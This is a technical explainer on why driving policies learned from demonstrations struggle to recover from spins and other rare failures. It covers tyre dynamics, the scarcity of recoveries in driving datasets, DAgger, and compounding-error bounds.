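# Recovery from spin-outs and other rare failures in learning to drive from demonstrations

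## How cars learn from demonstrations and what happens in a spin

In learning from demonstrations, also called imitation learning, engineers train a self-driving car's program on recordings of a competent driver so that it learns to act as that driver did. The method needs no hand-written rule for each situation, and recordings of human driving are plentiful. It is weak in situations the driver never got into. Good drivers seldom skid, run off the road or wander across a lane, so their recordings show very little about how to recover.

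In *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2025), a researcher drove 200 times in a car-racing game without leaving the track. A neural network trained on two of those drives turned too sharply while accelerating, which made the rear of the car slide and the car spin. None of the recorded drives showed how to recover from a spin.

### Policies, experts and copied actions

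A policy is the learned rule that turns what the car observes into steering, throttle and brake commands. The expert is the driver the policy copies, usually a human but sometimes another computer controller. A demonstration is a recording of what the expert observed and did. At each moment, the car is in a state s (its position, speed and surroundings, or the camera image used in their place) and the expert takes an action a.

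Behaviour cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning. It treats driving as a prediction exercise: the program sees many recorded states, each with the expert's action as the right answer, and adjusts the policy until its own answers come close. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, write the goal as an average over the expert's data. For N recorded moments, training looks for the policy π with the lowest loss

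L(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where π(sᵢ) is the policy's action in the i-th recorded state, aᵢ is what the expert did there, and ℓ measures the mismatch. A common choice for ℓ is the squared difference. If the expert turned the front wheels 3 degrees and the policy would turn them 5, that moment adds 4 to the sum.

Every sᵢ in the sum comes from the expert's driving, so a skid that the expert never had adds nothing to L. Two policies that agree on every recorded state get the same loss, even if they do opposite things in that skid.

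Once the policy drives, a different average matters. If C(s) is the cost of being in state s, then the cost of a drive of T steps is

J(π) = Σₜ E[C(sₜ)], for t = 1 to T

and now the states sₜ are the ones that the policy itself reaches. The difference between those states and the states in the training data is called covariate shift. A program that sorts photographs has no such trouble, because a wrong label on one picture does not change the next picture. A driving policy's action at one moment helps to decide the state at the next. A slight error puts the car slightly off the expert's path, where the policy has fewer examples to go on and is likelier to err again, by more. This is compounding error, and in the worst case the total grows with the square of the length of the drive. Spencer and colleagues trace the first observation of it to Dean Pomerleau's work on learned driving in 1989.

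In the paper's own example, a car learns to stop at a yellow light from recordings in which the driver's previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly, since a driver who is braking usually goes on braking. The policy comes to rely on the previous action, so braking once by mistake leads it to brake again, even though the car has not lost grip.

### Why a good score on recordings proves little

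Developers can test a policy in two ways. In open-loop testing, they run it on a recorded drive and compare its predicted actions or planned path with what the expert did. The policy's output does not change the recording. In closed-loop testing, the policy's actions move the car, in a simulator or on a road, and so determine the policy's next input. An open-loop test in effect puts the car back on the expert's path at every moment, so developers cannot learn from it what the policy would do two metres to the side. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists recovery and compounding errors among the things that log replay alone cannot establish.

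Closeness to the recording is a poor guide even to general driving ability. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven driving systems, using the distance between each system's planned path and the recorded one, and its driving score in CARLA, a widely used simulator of city traffic. If smaller distances reliably went with higher scores, the rank correlation would be near −1. The paper reports −0.36, which is indistinguishable from chance with seven systems, and recalculating from the seven pairs of numbers in its table gives about −0.14. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score, while the system with the best score, Hydra-NeXt, ranked in the middle on distance.

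A policy can predict well without having learned much about driving. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier result in which a small network received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, and still matched the best open-loop scores on a standard set of recordings. This shortcut works because a car usually keeps moving as it was.

Newer open-loop scores match closed-loop results more closely. The NAVSIM benchmark checks each planned path for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for progress. Across eight systems, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. That is a large improvement, although eight systems is a small sample and each plan covers only four seconds from a recorded start. Compounding error does not explain every remaining disagreement. SafeDrive, which fell furthest from the open-loop ranking to the closed-loop one,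 lost points in closed loop because it drove too slowly. These scores also average over whole routes of city traffic, so they are of little use for judging how a system handles skids.

### How a car spins

A car changes direction only through the forces at its four tyres. A tyre produces sideways force when it travels in a slightly different direction from the one it points in, and the angle between the two directions is the slip angle. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, describe three stages in how the force changes with this angle. At small angles, the force rises in proportion to the angle. It then peaks near the limit of friction. Past the peak, the tyre begins to slide and the force falls as the angle grows. Everyday driving stays below the peak, where more steering gives more turning.

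Cornering, braking and accelerating all draw on the same supply of grip. If a tyre carries a load F_z and the friction coefficient is μ, its total force in any direction cannot exceed μF_z. Engineers draw this limit as a circle, the friction circle. A tyre that already uses a force Fₓ to accelerate the car has at most

F_y,max = √((μF_z)² − Fₓ²)

left for cornering. The price of throttle starts low and climbs steeply. A tyre that spends 60 per cent of its grip on acceleration keeps 80 per cent for cornering; at 90 per cent it keeps 44, and at 100 it keeps nothing. In a rear-wheel-drive car the rear tyres pay the whole price, which is why hard acceleration in a corner can make the tail slide.

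Yaw rate and sideslip angle describe the slide. Yaw rate is how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the US road-safety regulator's rule that made stability control compulsory, explains it with a car that follows a circle painted on a parking lot. If the car takes ten seconds to drive half the circle, it turns 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees per second. Sideslip angle is the angle between where the car points and where it is moving, and it stays close to zero in normal driving.

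Gan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Envelope Constrained Nonlinear MPC for Distributed Drive Electric Vehicles Drifting*, give the equations that tie these together. Without a term for the special motors of their car, they read

dβ/dt = (F_f + F_r)/(mV) − r

dr/dt = (l_f F_f − l_r F_r)/I_z

where β is the sideslip angle, r the yaw rate, F_f and F_r the sideways forces at the front and rear tyres, m the car's mass, V its speed, I_z its resistance to rotation, and l_f and l_r the distances from the centre of gravity to the two axles. The upper equation compares two rotations. The tyre forces bend the car's path, the yaw rate turns its body, and sideslip changes whenever one gets ahead of the other. The lower one is a contest between the axles: in a corner the front tyres push the nose in, and the rear tyres hold the tail in line.

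In a steady corner the two pushes balance. If the rear tyres pass their peak, or the driver uses too much of their grip for throttle, F_r drops and the car rotates faster than the path bends, which is called oversteer. The growing sideslip increases the slip angle at the rear, which past the peak reduces F_r further, so the slide gets worse. Once the driver can no longer correct the rotation, the car has spun out. If the front tyres slide first, the car understeers and runs towards the outside of the corner.

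### Which slides end by themselves

For a fixed speed, steering angle and throttle, the two equations determine how any combination of sideslip and yaw rate will change. Engineers plot sideslip against yaw rate and draw an arrow at each point to show where the car's state goes next. Straight driving, with no sideslip or rotation, is in the middle of this map. It is stable, so the arrows near it lead back to it.

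Farther out, much depends on the direction of the car's rotation relative to its slide. If the nose points to the left of the direction of travel and the car is rotating to the right, the nose swings back into line and the slide shrinks without help, although a car that swings back too fast can overshoot into a slide on the other side. If the car is rotating to the left, the nose swings farther away and the slide grows, as happens when a car oversteers in a left-hand bend. When Ilie and colleagues started a simple path-following controller from many points on the map, it recovered almost only from those where the rotation was already reducing the slide.

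The map also has points where the forces balance while the car is sliding. These are the drifts that rally drivers hold, and they are called saddle points because the arrows lead towards them from two sides and away from them on the other two. Gan and colleagues show that a saddle appears when the front tyres are still on the rising stretch and the rear tyres are past their peak. A small deviation from any balance point has two parts, each of which changes with time as e^(λt), with its own λ. At a saddle, the part with a negative λ shrinks, while the part with a positive λ grows until it dominates. If the positive λ is 2 per second, for example, an error of one degree becomes about seven degrees in a second. A driver therefore has to correct constantly to hold a drift.

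Steering and braking both change the car's phase portrait, as Bobier-Tiu, Beal and colleagues (2018) show in *Vehicle control synthesis using phase portraits of planar dynamics*. As the driver turns the wheel further into a corner, the stable point and one of the saddles move towards each other, and beyond a critical angle both disappear. The car then has no steady way round the corner with the wheel held still. In *Drifting Maneuver Investigation via Phase Plane Analysis of Experimental Data*, Righetti, Napolitano dell'Annunziata and colleagues (2024) found this moment in measurements from Stanford University's electric DeLorean, driven by the professional driver Ken Gushi. Gushi began to steer the other way at almost the same instant as the stable point disappeared in their model.

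### Steering the wrong way on purpose

Counter-steering means turning the front wheels away from the corner, towards the direction the car is moving. This reduces the slip angle of the front tyres and therefore the force that swings the nose into the corner. With enough counter-steering, that force reverses. Easing off the throttle also helps because it leaves the rear tyres more grip to hold the tail in line. In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who applies too much throttle with the front wheels about 6 degrees into the turn. Their safety controller overrode the driver to prevent a spin, removing up to 678 of the 856 newton-metres of torque and turning the front wheels to roughly 38 degrees in the opposite direction.

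Gushi's drift shows the same reversal on a real car. The steering angle changed sign and then hovered around 25 degrees, while the yaw rate kept its sign, so the car kept turning one way with its front wheels pointing the other. Gushi is a professional and was drifting deliberately, but the rear tyres are past their peak grip in an accidental spin too.

Recordings of ordinary cornering show the opposite pattern, in which the driver steers left when the car turns left. A policy that applies this pattern when the car spins to the left will steer further left and make the spin worse. Human drivers have the same difficulty. According to NHTSA, the average driver has only experienced the range where the car's heading responds in proportion to the steering wheel. Above about half a g of sideways acceleration on dry pavement, this relation changes and the familiar steering movements are no longer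 correct.

A policy may still steer in the correct direction during a spin. Neural networks do not have to extrapolate linearly, and a policy that has learned to point the nose back along the lane would also steer right when a spin swings the nose too far left. But it would have no examples of how much to steer in a slide, or of when to straighten the wheels before the car snaps round the other way. Recordings of real slides would supply examples, though imperfect ones. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) notes that even skilled drivers struggle to give perfect demonstrations under oversteer.

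Friction limits the force at each tyre and the steering can turn only so far, so no driver can catch a car that rotates too fast at too large an angle. Dallas and colleagues locate the boundary by simulating the car at full counter-steer with no throttle, which recovers nearly every recoverable state. Outside the boundary, the car spins whatever the driver does. Ilie and colleagues tested controllers on a simulated one-tenth-scale car, and none recovered from about 80 degrees of sideslip at two full rotations a second. Their trials show only that those controllers failed, whereas the boundary of Dallas and colleagues follows from the tyre forces, for one speed and one level of friction. Recovery also depends on the road, since a slide that a driver could catch on an empty test track may need more width than a lane has.

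### Three grades of failure

Recovery means the actions that return a car to normal driving after a failure. Researchers set their own criteria for when a car has recovered, and they study recovery from very different failures.

The mildest failure is a small offset in the lane. The car is somewhat to one side or points slightly off course, but its tyres are well within their limits of grip. It can recover with ordinary steering, though the movement has to be larger than those in the recordings. Most experiments on learned driving create only this failure.

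A car can also leave the road while its tyres still grip. NHTSA distinguishes these departures, which come from inattention or drowsiness, from loss of control, and notes that stability control cannot prevent them. The car still steers normally, but the policy has no examples of the view from the verge or the oncoming lane, or of the route back.

When a car loses grip, its response to the controls changes too. Steering has less effect, the throttle affects the car's direction as well as its speed, and the correct steering angle can be in the opposite direction from normal. Spin-outs belong to this grade. Understeer fits less neatly, because the front tyres slide but the car does not rotate out of control. A car that enters a bend much too fast will leave the road this way even with stability control.

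NHTSA describes over-correction in an emergency as a typical way drivers begin to lose directional stability. A policy can likewise turn a small offset into a skid by jerking the wheel to correct it.

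## What recorded driving contains and why recoveries are missing

Drivers in ordinary traffic sometimes skid or run off the road, and a large enough set of recordings will include some of these events. The best counts come from SHRP 2, a US study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of about 3,400 volunteers between 2010 and 2013. Researchers call such a study naturalistic because the volunteers drove where they normally would.

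### Crashes, near-crashes and slides

SHRP 2 covers about 35 million miles and more than a million hours of video, according to the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) lists 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes, or one near-crash in about 13,000 miles. Of the crashes, 637 were low-risk tyre strikes, such as hitting a kerb on a tight turn, and only 271 were serious enough that the police would probably have wanted a report.

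An event counts as a near-crash if somebody has to brake, steer or accelerate rapidly to avoid a crash and the car stays on the road. If a tyre leaves the road unintentionally, the event counts as a crash, even if the driver immediately steers back. Some of the recoveries that would be most useful to a learner are therefore classified as crashes.

Neither category singles out slides. The SHRP 2 team came closest with automatic filters, which it ran over the recordings before people checked the video. One filter looked for cars travelling at 30 miles an hour or more that rotated at 8 degrees per second in one direction and then the other within three quarters of a second. A fishtailing car does this, but so does a car that swerves with all four tyres gripping. The reviewers confirmed 134 events from this filter (25 crashes, 61 near-crashes and 48 milder conflicts), or about four per million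 miles. Another filter picked out activations of stability control in the cars that reported them. The reviewers confirmed only about 1 per cent of its flags, which left 62 events.

Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study*, count the near-crashes that were the driver's own fault and sort them by type. Drivers aged 35 to 54 had 103 per million miles, of which 72.5 were near rear-end collisions and only 2.5 were near road departures. Across all the age groups they studied, drivers escaped by braking alone in 73 per cent of near-crashes and by braking and steering in another 23 per cent, so even a policy trained only on near-crashes would mostly learn to brake.

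All these rates are probably too low. Hankey and colleagues warned that many near-crashes remained undetected, and a later release of the database added more than 3,000 events.

### An estimate in seconds

The rate of near road departures is the closest published figure to a rate of lost control, but it is a rough substitute. It includes drivers who drifted towards the verge with full grip, and it leaves out skids that never threatened to take the car off the road. Inattention is common in crashes. Seacrist, Maheshwari and colleagues, in *In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions*, reviewed 369 at-fault crashes from SHRP 2, of which 202 were road departures. In 56 per cent of the 369, the main cause was the driver's failure to notice something.

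KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) compares a driving policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings with NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which was trained on 80,000 hours that NVIDIA probably selected from more than a million hours. Dividing SHRP 2's miles by its hours gives an average speed of about 35 miles an hour. At that speed, 1,800 hours of driving covers 63,000 miles, and at 2.5 events per million miles, the expected number of events is 0.16. The table assumes that each recovery lasts five seconds.

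| Training data | Expected events | Seconds of recovery | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public recordings used by KE:SAI, 1,800 hours | 0.16 | 0.8 | 6.5 million |
| Alpamayo 1, 80,000 hours, if typical of ordinary driving | 7 | 35 | 288 million |
| Alpamayo 1, if NVIDIA kept every event from a million hours | 88 | 440 | 288 million |

For typical driving, this is one second of recovery in about 2,300 hours. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, it would be one second in about 23 hours.

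The last row matters because curators can select for rare events as well as against them. NVIDIA has not released the Alpamayo data, so outsiders cannot check whether it selected for rare events or against them. KE:SAI describes driving data in general as mostly nominal, or uneventful.

### Why there are so few

Competent drivers seldom get into situations they have to recover from. Teenagers in SHRP 2 had 12.6 near road departures per million miles, five times the rate of drivers aged 35 to 54, and six times as many at-fault crashes. A developer who picks careful, experienced drivers as experts gets cleaner demonstrations but fewer recoveries. Recording in fine weather has a similar effect. NHTSA's *Contributing Factors to Run-off-road Crashes and Near-crashes* (2009), which used an earlier naturalistic study of 100 cars, found that cars ran off the road, or nearly did, more often per mile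 on slippery roads and in poor visibility.

Stability control stops some skids before they develop by braking individual wheels and, if necessary, reducing engine torque. The European Commission cites a Swedish study from 2003 in which cars with the system were 22 per cent less likely to crash, and had 38 per cent fewer crashes in snow. In the United States, NHTSA made it standard on certain light vehicles built from September 2011, when SHRP 2 was already under way, so newer recordings may contain fewer slides than SHRP 2 does. It is hard to say how many fewer. *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* compares US trends from 1991 to 2021 with the projected benefits and finds much smaller effects than projected, which other factors could also explain. Crash rates also measure skids only indirectly, since most skids presumably end without a crash.

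The system also spoils some of the remaining recoveries as demonstrations. If it saves the car by braking one front wheel, the recording of the driver's steering and pedals does not include that braking. A policy with a single brake command could not copy it anyway.

Selecting only clean drives removes more recoveries from the data. The 200 drives recorded for Zhu and colleagues' racer, for example, were all clean. Drivers can skid on purpose to record recoveries, but this requires a large empty surface and puts the driver and the car at risk. Even skilled drivers find skid control hard to demonstrate well.

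The few recoveries that survive all this have almost no weight in training. If a fraction p of the recorded moments are recoveries, the average loss is

L = (1 − p) L_normal + p L_recovery

With the estimate above, p is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose a policy's steering is wrong by 1 degree in all normal driving and by 40 degrees in every recovery. With a squared loss, L_normal is 1, L_recovery is 1,600, and the average is about 1.0002. Eliminating the error in every recovery would reduce the average loss by about 0.0002, and so would making steering in normal driving more accurate by a ten-thousandth of a degree.

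The shortage of recovery examples is a bigger obstacle than their low weight in training. Developers can easily raise the weight by repeating the recovery moments or multiplying their loss, and a large network may fit a few odd examples even without this. But repeating seven recoveries a million times still covers at most seven combinations of speed, road and angle of slide.

### Mistakes in racing data

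Racing recordings should contain more real losses of grip, because the drivers are trying to use all the available grip. *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* (2024) provides 927 laps by 15 people in Assetto Corsa, a simulator that professional drivers use for practice. One was a professional e-sports driver, four were experts, five were casual players and five had never used a racing simulator. They drove as fast as they could for at least five laps per track and car. A lap did not count if three or more wheels left the track or the car stayed below 5 km/h for more than two seconds, but the driver could carry on.

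The set-up therefore allowed recoveries, and it would be surprising if beginners in a 530-horsepower car had produced none. The *Dataset Card for Assetto Corsa Gym* doesn't mention a filter for failed laps or give a count of spins or invalid laps, so it is unclear how many recoveries are in the published files. The totals also look too low for a set of complete laps. The 117 laps at Monza in the Formula 3 car contain 288,582 steps. At 25 steps a second, the rate in the benchmark's own experiments, the average lap would take under 99 seconds, but the best human lap took 104. At the 50 steps a second given on the dataset card, the average would be about 49 seconds. Either some laps are incomplete or the steps are further apart than both rates imply. Anyone with the files could look for slides directly, since the simulator's telemetry includes the yaw rate, the slip angle of each tyre and the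 number of tyres off the track.

The dataset also has 64 million steps from policies that learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. These policies started untrained and must have failed often, but their runs, unlike the humans', ended as soon as three wheels were off the track. Their data can therefore include recoveries from slides on the track, but not drives back from the grass.

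Recordings of failure can harm a policy that clones them. A lap with a spin contains a mistake, such as too much throttle in the corner, then a slide, then an attempt at correction. Behaviour cloning treats all three as correct. Suppose drivers pass through the same state ten times, nine times at 40 per cent throttle and once at 100, and the full-throttle pass ends in a spin. A policy trained with a squared loss learns the average, 46 per cent, and close to the limit of grip the extra six points could be enough to start a slide. Some newer policies learn the whole range of recorded actions and pick one. Such a policy would avoid the averaging, but it might use full throttle one time in ten.

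A developer can instead cut the recording where the slide begins and train only on what follows. The right place to cut is hard to find, because a driver who enters a corner too fast has made the mistake well before the tyres lose grip. The correction may also be bad. If a beginner counter-steers too late and spins anyway, the policy is trained on a wrong example in states where it has no others.

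One test in the benchmark examined driver skill, using a reinforcement-learning program rather than a pure cloner. The program practised on the Barcelona track while also training on human laps. It learned faster with laps by the better drivers, while laps by the weaker ones helped early on but led to slower lap times later. Unlike a cloner, the program could unlearn bad habits through practice and reward. The test measured lap times and did not measure recovery from spins.

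### Staging failures on purpose

If recoveries are missing, people can produce them deliberately. A driver could put the car on the verge or into a skid, start recording, and then recover. Starting the recording after the mistake keeps the mistake out of the data.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, doubt that staging failures works well. They study two-armed robots that do household tasks, with demonstrations from people who steer the arms. They argue that different policies make different mistakes, so people who stage failures have to guess what will go wrong, and may practise recovering from situations the robot never gets into while missing the ones it does.

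Their alternative is to train a policy on ordinary demonstrations, then run it while a person watches. When failure looks imminent, the person takes over, moves the arms back to a position familiar from the demonstrations, and completes that step of the task. The episode ends there, because the later steps would start from states that the person had helped to create. The new training data consist of the person's actions and any complete successes by the robot alone, which leaves out the robot's mistakes. They then retrain the policy and repeat the process.

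After a total of five hours of data, the robot hung a shirt on a hanger and the hanger on a rack in 78.3 per cent of 60 trials. An earlier system had reached 75 per cent on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations, but it used different equipment. In the team's own comparison on the shirt task, the method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations. It also did better than HG-DAgger, an earlier method in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong and mostly continues the task from there.

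Hu and colleagues object to staging failures, but they did not test this objection by comparing their data with staged failures. In earlier work that they cite, Brandfonbrener and colleagues had operators stage failures and recoveries for a reinforcement-learning method and found the data useful.

A later robot study weakens the objection further. In *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) use a simulator to generate many variations of a single demonstration that go off course and still succeed. They keep those that stray far enough to be informative, without using the policy that will learn from them. On a task that involves turning a box, a policy trained on this data succeeded 82 per cent of the time on the real robot, compared with 35 per cent for one trained on data that varied only the starting positions. So recoveries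 can be valuable even if they do not come from the learner's own failures. They may be more valuable when they do, but neither study tested this.

Both studies concern small departures by a robot arm, which differ from a car's skid in two important ways. Much of the benefit in *RaC* comes from trying again. If each attempt succeeds half the time, three attempts all fail only one time in eight. An arm can back away from a shirt and try again, but a car that has begun to spin cannot return to the start of the corner. A person who takes over the car also has far less time to correct it.

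On the other hand, skids are easier to stage realistically than a robot's fumbles. Only a few quantities govern a slide, and the tyres respond the same way whether a learner or a stunt driver caused it. A test driver on a wet, empty surface could cover much of the range of possible slides without knowing anything about the policy. But the policy may also have to steer by camera, and a skid on an empty test surface looks different from one between a guard rail and an oncoming lorry.

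## What theory says about errors that build up

A learner whose demonstrations include no recoveries may still drive well if it rarely needs to recover. Its performance depends on how often it makes a mistake and how much of the drive each mistake spoils. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) combines these two factors in a bound that grows with the square of the length of the drive. Later work disputes when that bound applies.

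### The quadratic bound

Suppose the policy chooses a different action from the expert's at a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own drives. Each step costs between 0 and 1. Now assume the worst about what follows a mistake: the policy never gets back to the expert's path, and every remaining step costs 1. In a drive of T steps, a mistake at step t then costs up to T − t + 1. If a mistake is equally likely at every step, the expected loss is at most

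ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

or about half of T²ε. If the mistakes cluster near the start, each one spoils almost the whole drive and the loss can approach T²ε. The general bound allows for this:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected cost of a drive, π the policy and π* the expert. One factor of T counts the chances to make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

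The policy that Kieto (2026) trained for a city simulator in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. The table assumes that rate and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each decision.

| Length of drive | Steps | Average steps lost, no recovery | Average steps lost, recovery within 20 steps | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,200 | about 70 | 2.4 | 144 |
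| 2 minutes | 2,400 | about 266 | 4.8 | 576 |
| 10 minutes | 12,000 | about 5,000 | 24 | 14,400 |

In this example, 89 per cent of the one-minute drives contain no mistake. A learner that never recovers loses about half a minute in each of the other 11 per cent. Doubling the drive to two minutes almost quadruples its average loss, but only doubles the loss of a learner that recovers. To match the recovering learner's loss over one minute, the learner that never recovers would have to make one-thirtieth as many mistakes, or about 1 in 300,000 steps. At ten minutes the bound is useless, because T²ε is more than the number of steps in the drive.

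The bound describes a worst case. Some artificial problems reach quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions, but in many real tasks errors grow more slowly. Kieto used plain behaviour cloning, and the policy drove alone on simulated roads for hours without a collision, though this is the author's observation and not a controlled count. The recordings started up to 25 centimetres off the lane's centre and up to 3 degrees off its heading, so they contained some small corrections.

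### Copying the last action

The bound uses only the average rate of mistakes, but mistakes matter far more at some moments than at others. At 20 decisions a second, a driver's action is usually the same as the one before. If a driver presses or releases the brake 12 times in a minute, a policy that always repeats the driver's previous action agrees with the driver at 1,188 of 1,200 steps, or 99 per cent, but is wrong all 12 times the driver presses or releases the brake. Researchers call this the copycat problem.

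In recorded data, the previous action is always the expert's, so copying it looks safe. When the policy drives, it copies its own previous action, which is why the car in Spencer and colleagues' yellow-light example keeps braking. Hiding the previous action from the policy may not fix this, because the policy can infer much of it from the car's speed and acceleration.

Researchers disagree about the cause. De Haan and colleagues argued in 2019 that the policy confuses cause and effect, mistaking a by-product of the driver's decision for the reason behind it. Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing is hidden from the learner in those experiments, and that cloning would find the right rule given unlimited data from every kind of situation and a flexible enough policy. They attribute the problem to limited data or a policy that cannot represent the expert, and say the remaining errors concentrate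 where one error leads to more.

Their own test of the effect is weak. When they added the previous action to the inputs of a policy for a simulated two-legged walker, its average score fell from 5,349 to 4,451, but the scores varied by more than that. Scores on most of the other tasks hardly changed.

A copycat policy would do badly in a spin whichever account is right, because it would keep repeating the last steering angle when it needed to counter-steer.

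### How DAgger works

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, attack covariate shift by collecting expert actions in the states that the learner reaches. Their method is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives. In early rounds the expert may take over some of the decisions at random, so that a poor policy does not spend the whole run in hopeless states.
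3. For every state on that run, the expert states what action they would have taken.
4. Engineers add these labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

DAgger keeps the old data because each new policy changes which states the car reaches. A policy trained only on the latest run could lose the ability to handle states that earlier policies reached. Training on all the data makes DAgger a no-regret method, meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight.

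The guarantee depends on how much one mistake costs. Suppose the policy takes one wrong action and the expert then drives to the end. Let u be the largest extra cost that this can cause, compared with the expert driving from the same state without the wrong action. If the policy errs at a fraction ε of the steps in its own drives, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof compares a series of drives in which the policy hands over to the expert one step later each time. In the first, the expert drives all T steps. In the second, the policy drives the first step and the expert drives the rest, and so on until the policy drives them all. Each change replaces one expert action with one of the policy's, which adds at most u if the action is wrong and nothing if it is right. If the expert can always undo a mistake within 20 steps, u is at most 20, and the example above gives 20 × 1,200 × 0.0001 = 2.4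 steps.

For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove that one of the policies comes within a constant of this bound after roughly uT rounds, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on all the states collected. With u = 20 and one-minute drives, that is 24,000 rounds. The proof also assumes unlimited driving in each round and a loss function with a single well-defined minimum, which neural networks do not have. In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. In the team's kart-racing test, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

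### When a mistake cannot be undone

If even the expert cannot recover, one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive. Then u is about T, so uTε becomes T²ε. In the one-minute example, DAgger's bound rises from 2.4 steps to 144, the same as for cloning.

Spencer and colleagues illustrate this with three small artificial problems. Where a single correct action would undo a mistake, cloning's loss can still reach T²ε, because the learner has never seen that action. Where recovery takes k steps, DAgger's loss grows as kTε, while cloning's can still reach T²ε. Where recovery is impossible, any method's loss can reach T²ε.

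The guarantee looks strong again if the cost of a step measures only whether the policy disagrees with the expert. A wrong action then has a cost of 1, and u is 1 even in a spin. But this cost ignores the state of the car. A policy that steers into a wall gets a perfect score if, at every step, it steers as an expert unable to prevent the crash would.

DAgger could still reduce the number of spins. The learner's own drives include the second before a slide starts, when less throttle would have prevented it, and the expert can label those states too. The slide itself is harder to label, because the expert has to say how they would steer while the learner controls the car, without feeling the effect of their own correction. On a real road, the engineers would also have to let the car skid to collect these labels.

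### Three regimes of covariate shift

An expert who labels the learner's mistakes is expensive, and Spencer and colleagues ask when a developer can do without one. Their answer depends on whether the policy can represent the expert's behaviour and whether the expert's recordings cover the states the learner reaches.

In the easy regime, the policy could learn the expert's rule exactly. With enough data, its error falls to zero, so there is no error to compound. Spencer and colleagues found that many standard tests of imitation learning are this easy. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored 5,349 on the walker, compared with the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on a simulated running animal, compared with the expert's 4,487. Good results on those tests are therefore weak evidence about compounding error.

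The Goldilocks regime is moderately difficult. The policy cannot copy the expert perfectly, for instance because it lacks some of the expert's information, but the expert visits every state that the learner will visit, if only rarely. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit the same state. The extra cost of cloning is then at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. A developer with a simulator can improve on this bound without asking the expert again, by running the learner to see which states it reaches and giving more weight in training to the expert's recordings of those states. If the estimated weights are accurate, the factor C disappears from the bound.

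In the hard regime, the policy cannot copy the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visited. Reweighting the demonstrations cannot make up for having none from those states. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the learner needs repeated access to the expert in this regime.

"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" speculates that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice, but loss of control in ordinary driving data seems closer to the hard regime. The estimate from US traffic was about one second of recovery in 2,300 hours of driving. A learner that spent 1 per cent of its time in such states would visit them some 80,000 times as often as the drivers did, so C would be at least 80,000. The Goldilocks bound improves on T²ε only if C times u is less than T, and T is 1,200 for a minute's drive. The expert's few recoveries therefore keep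 C finite but don't make the Goldilocks bound better than T²ε.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

Ross and Bagnell's bound assumes that the error rate per step stays fixed as drives get longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead fixes the number of recorded drives, so longer drives also contain more examples to learn from.

Their analysis uses the logarithmic loss. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. An expert action that the policy considered 50 per cent likely costs 0.69, and one it considered 1 per cent likely costs 4.6. If the total reward of a drive lies between 0 and R and there are n recorded drives, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner falls short of the expert by at most

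8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The length of the drive does not appear except through R. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R is T, and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². For a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, 14,000 recorded drives limit the shortfall to 1 per cent of R, whether the drives last a minute or an hour.

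The proof does not require the learner to recover from mistakes, because it treats a drive as lost from the first disagreement with the expert. Until then the learner's drive and the expert's are identical, so the chance of any disagreement is the same on the expert's drives as on the learner's own. Training on n whole drives reduces this chance in proportion to 1/n. If the chance for a whole drive stays the same as T grows, the error rate per step, ε, must fall roughly as 1/T, so εT² grows roughly as T. The older bound remains correct for a fixed ε.

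The result needs several conditions:

- The expert's exact rule is one of the candidate policies.
- The same rule applies throughout the drive. If the learner needs a separate rule for every step, the quadratic growth returns.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same state. For a variable expert, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many drives, and the number of drives needed can again grow as T².
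- The learner can match the expert's actions exactly.

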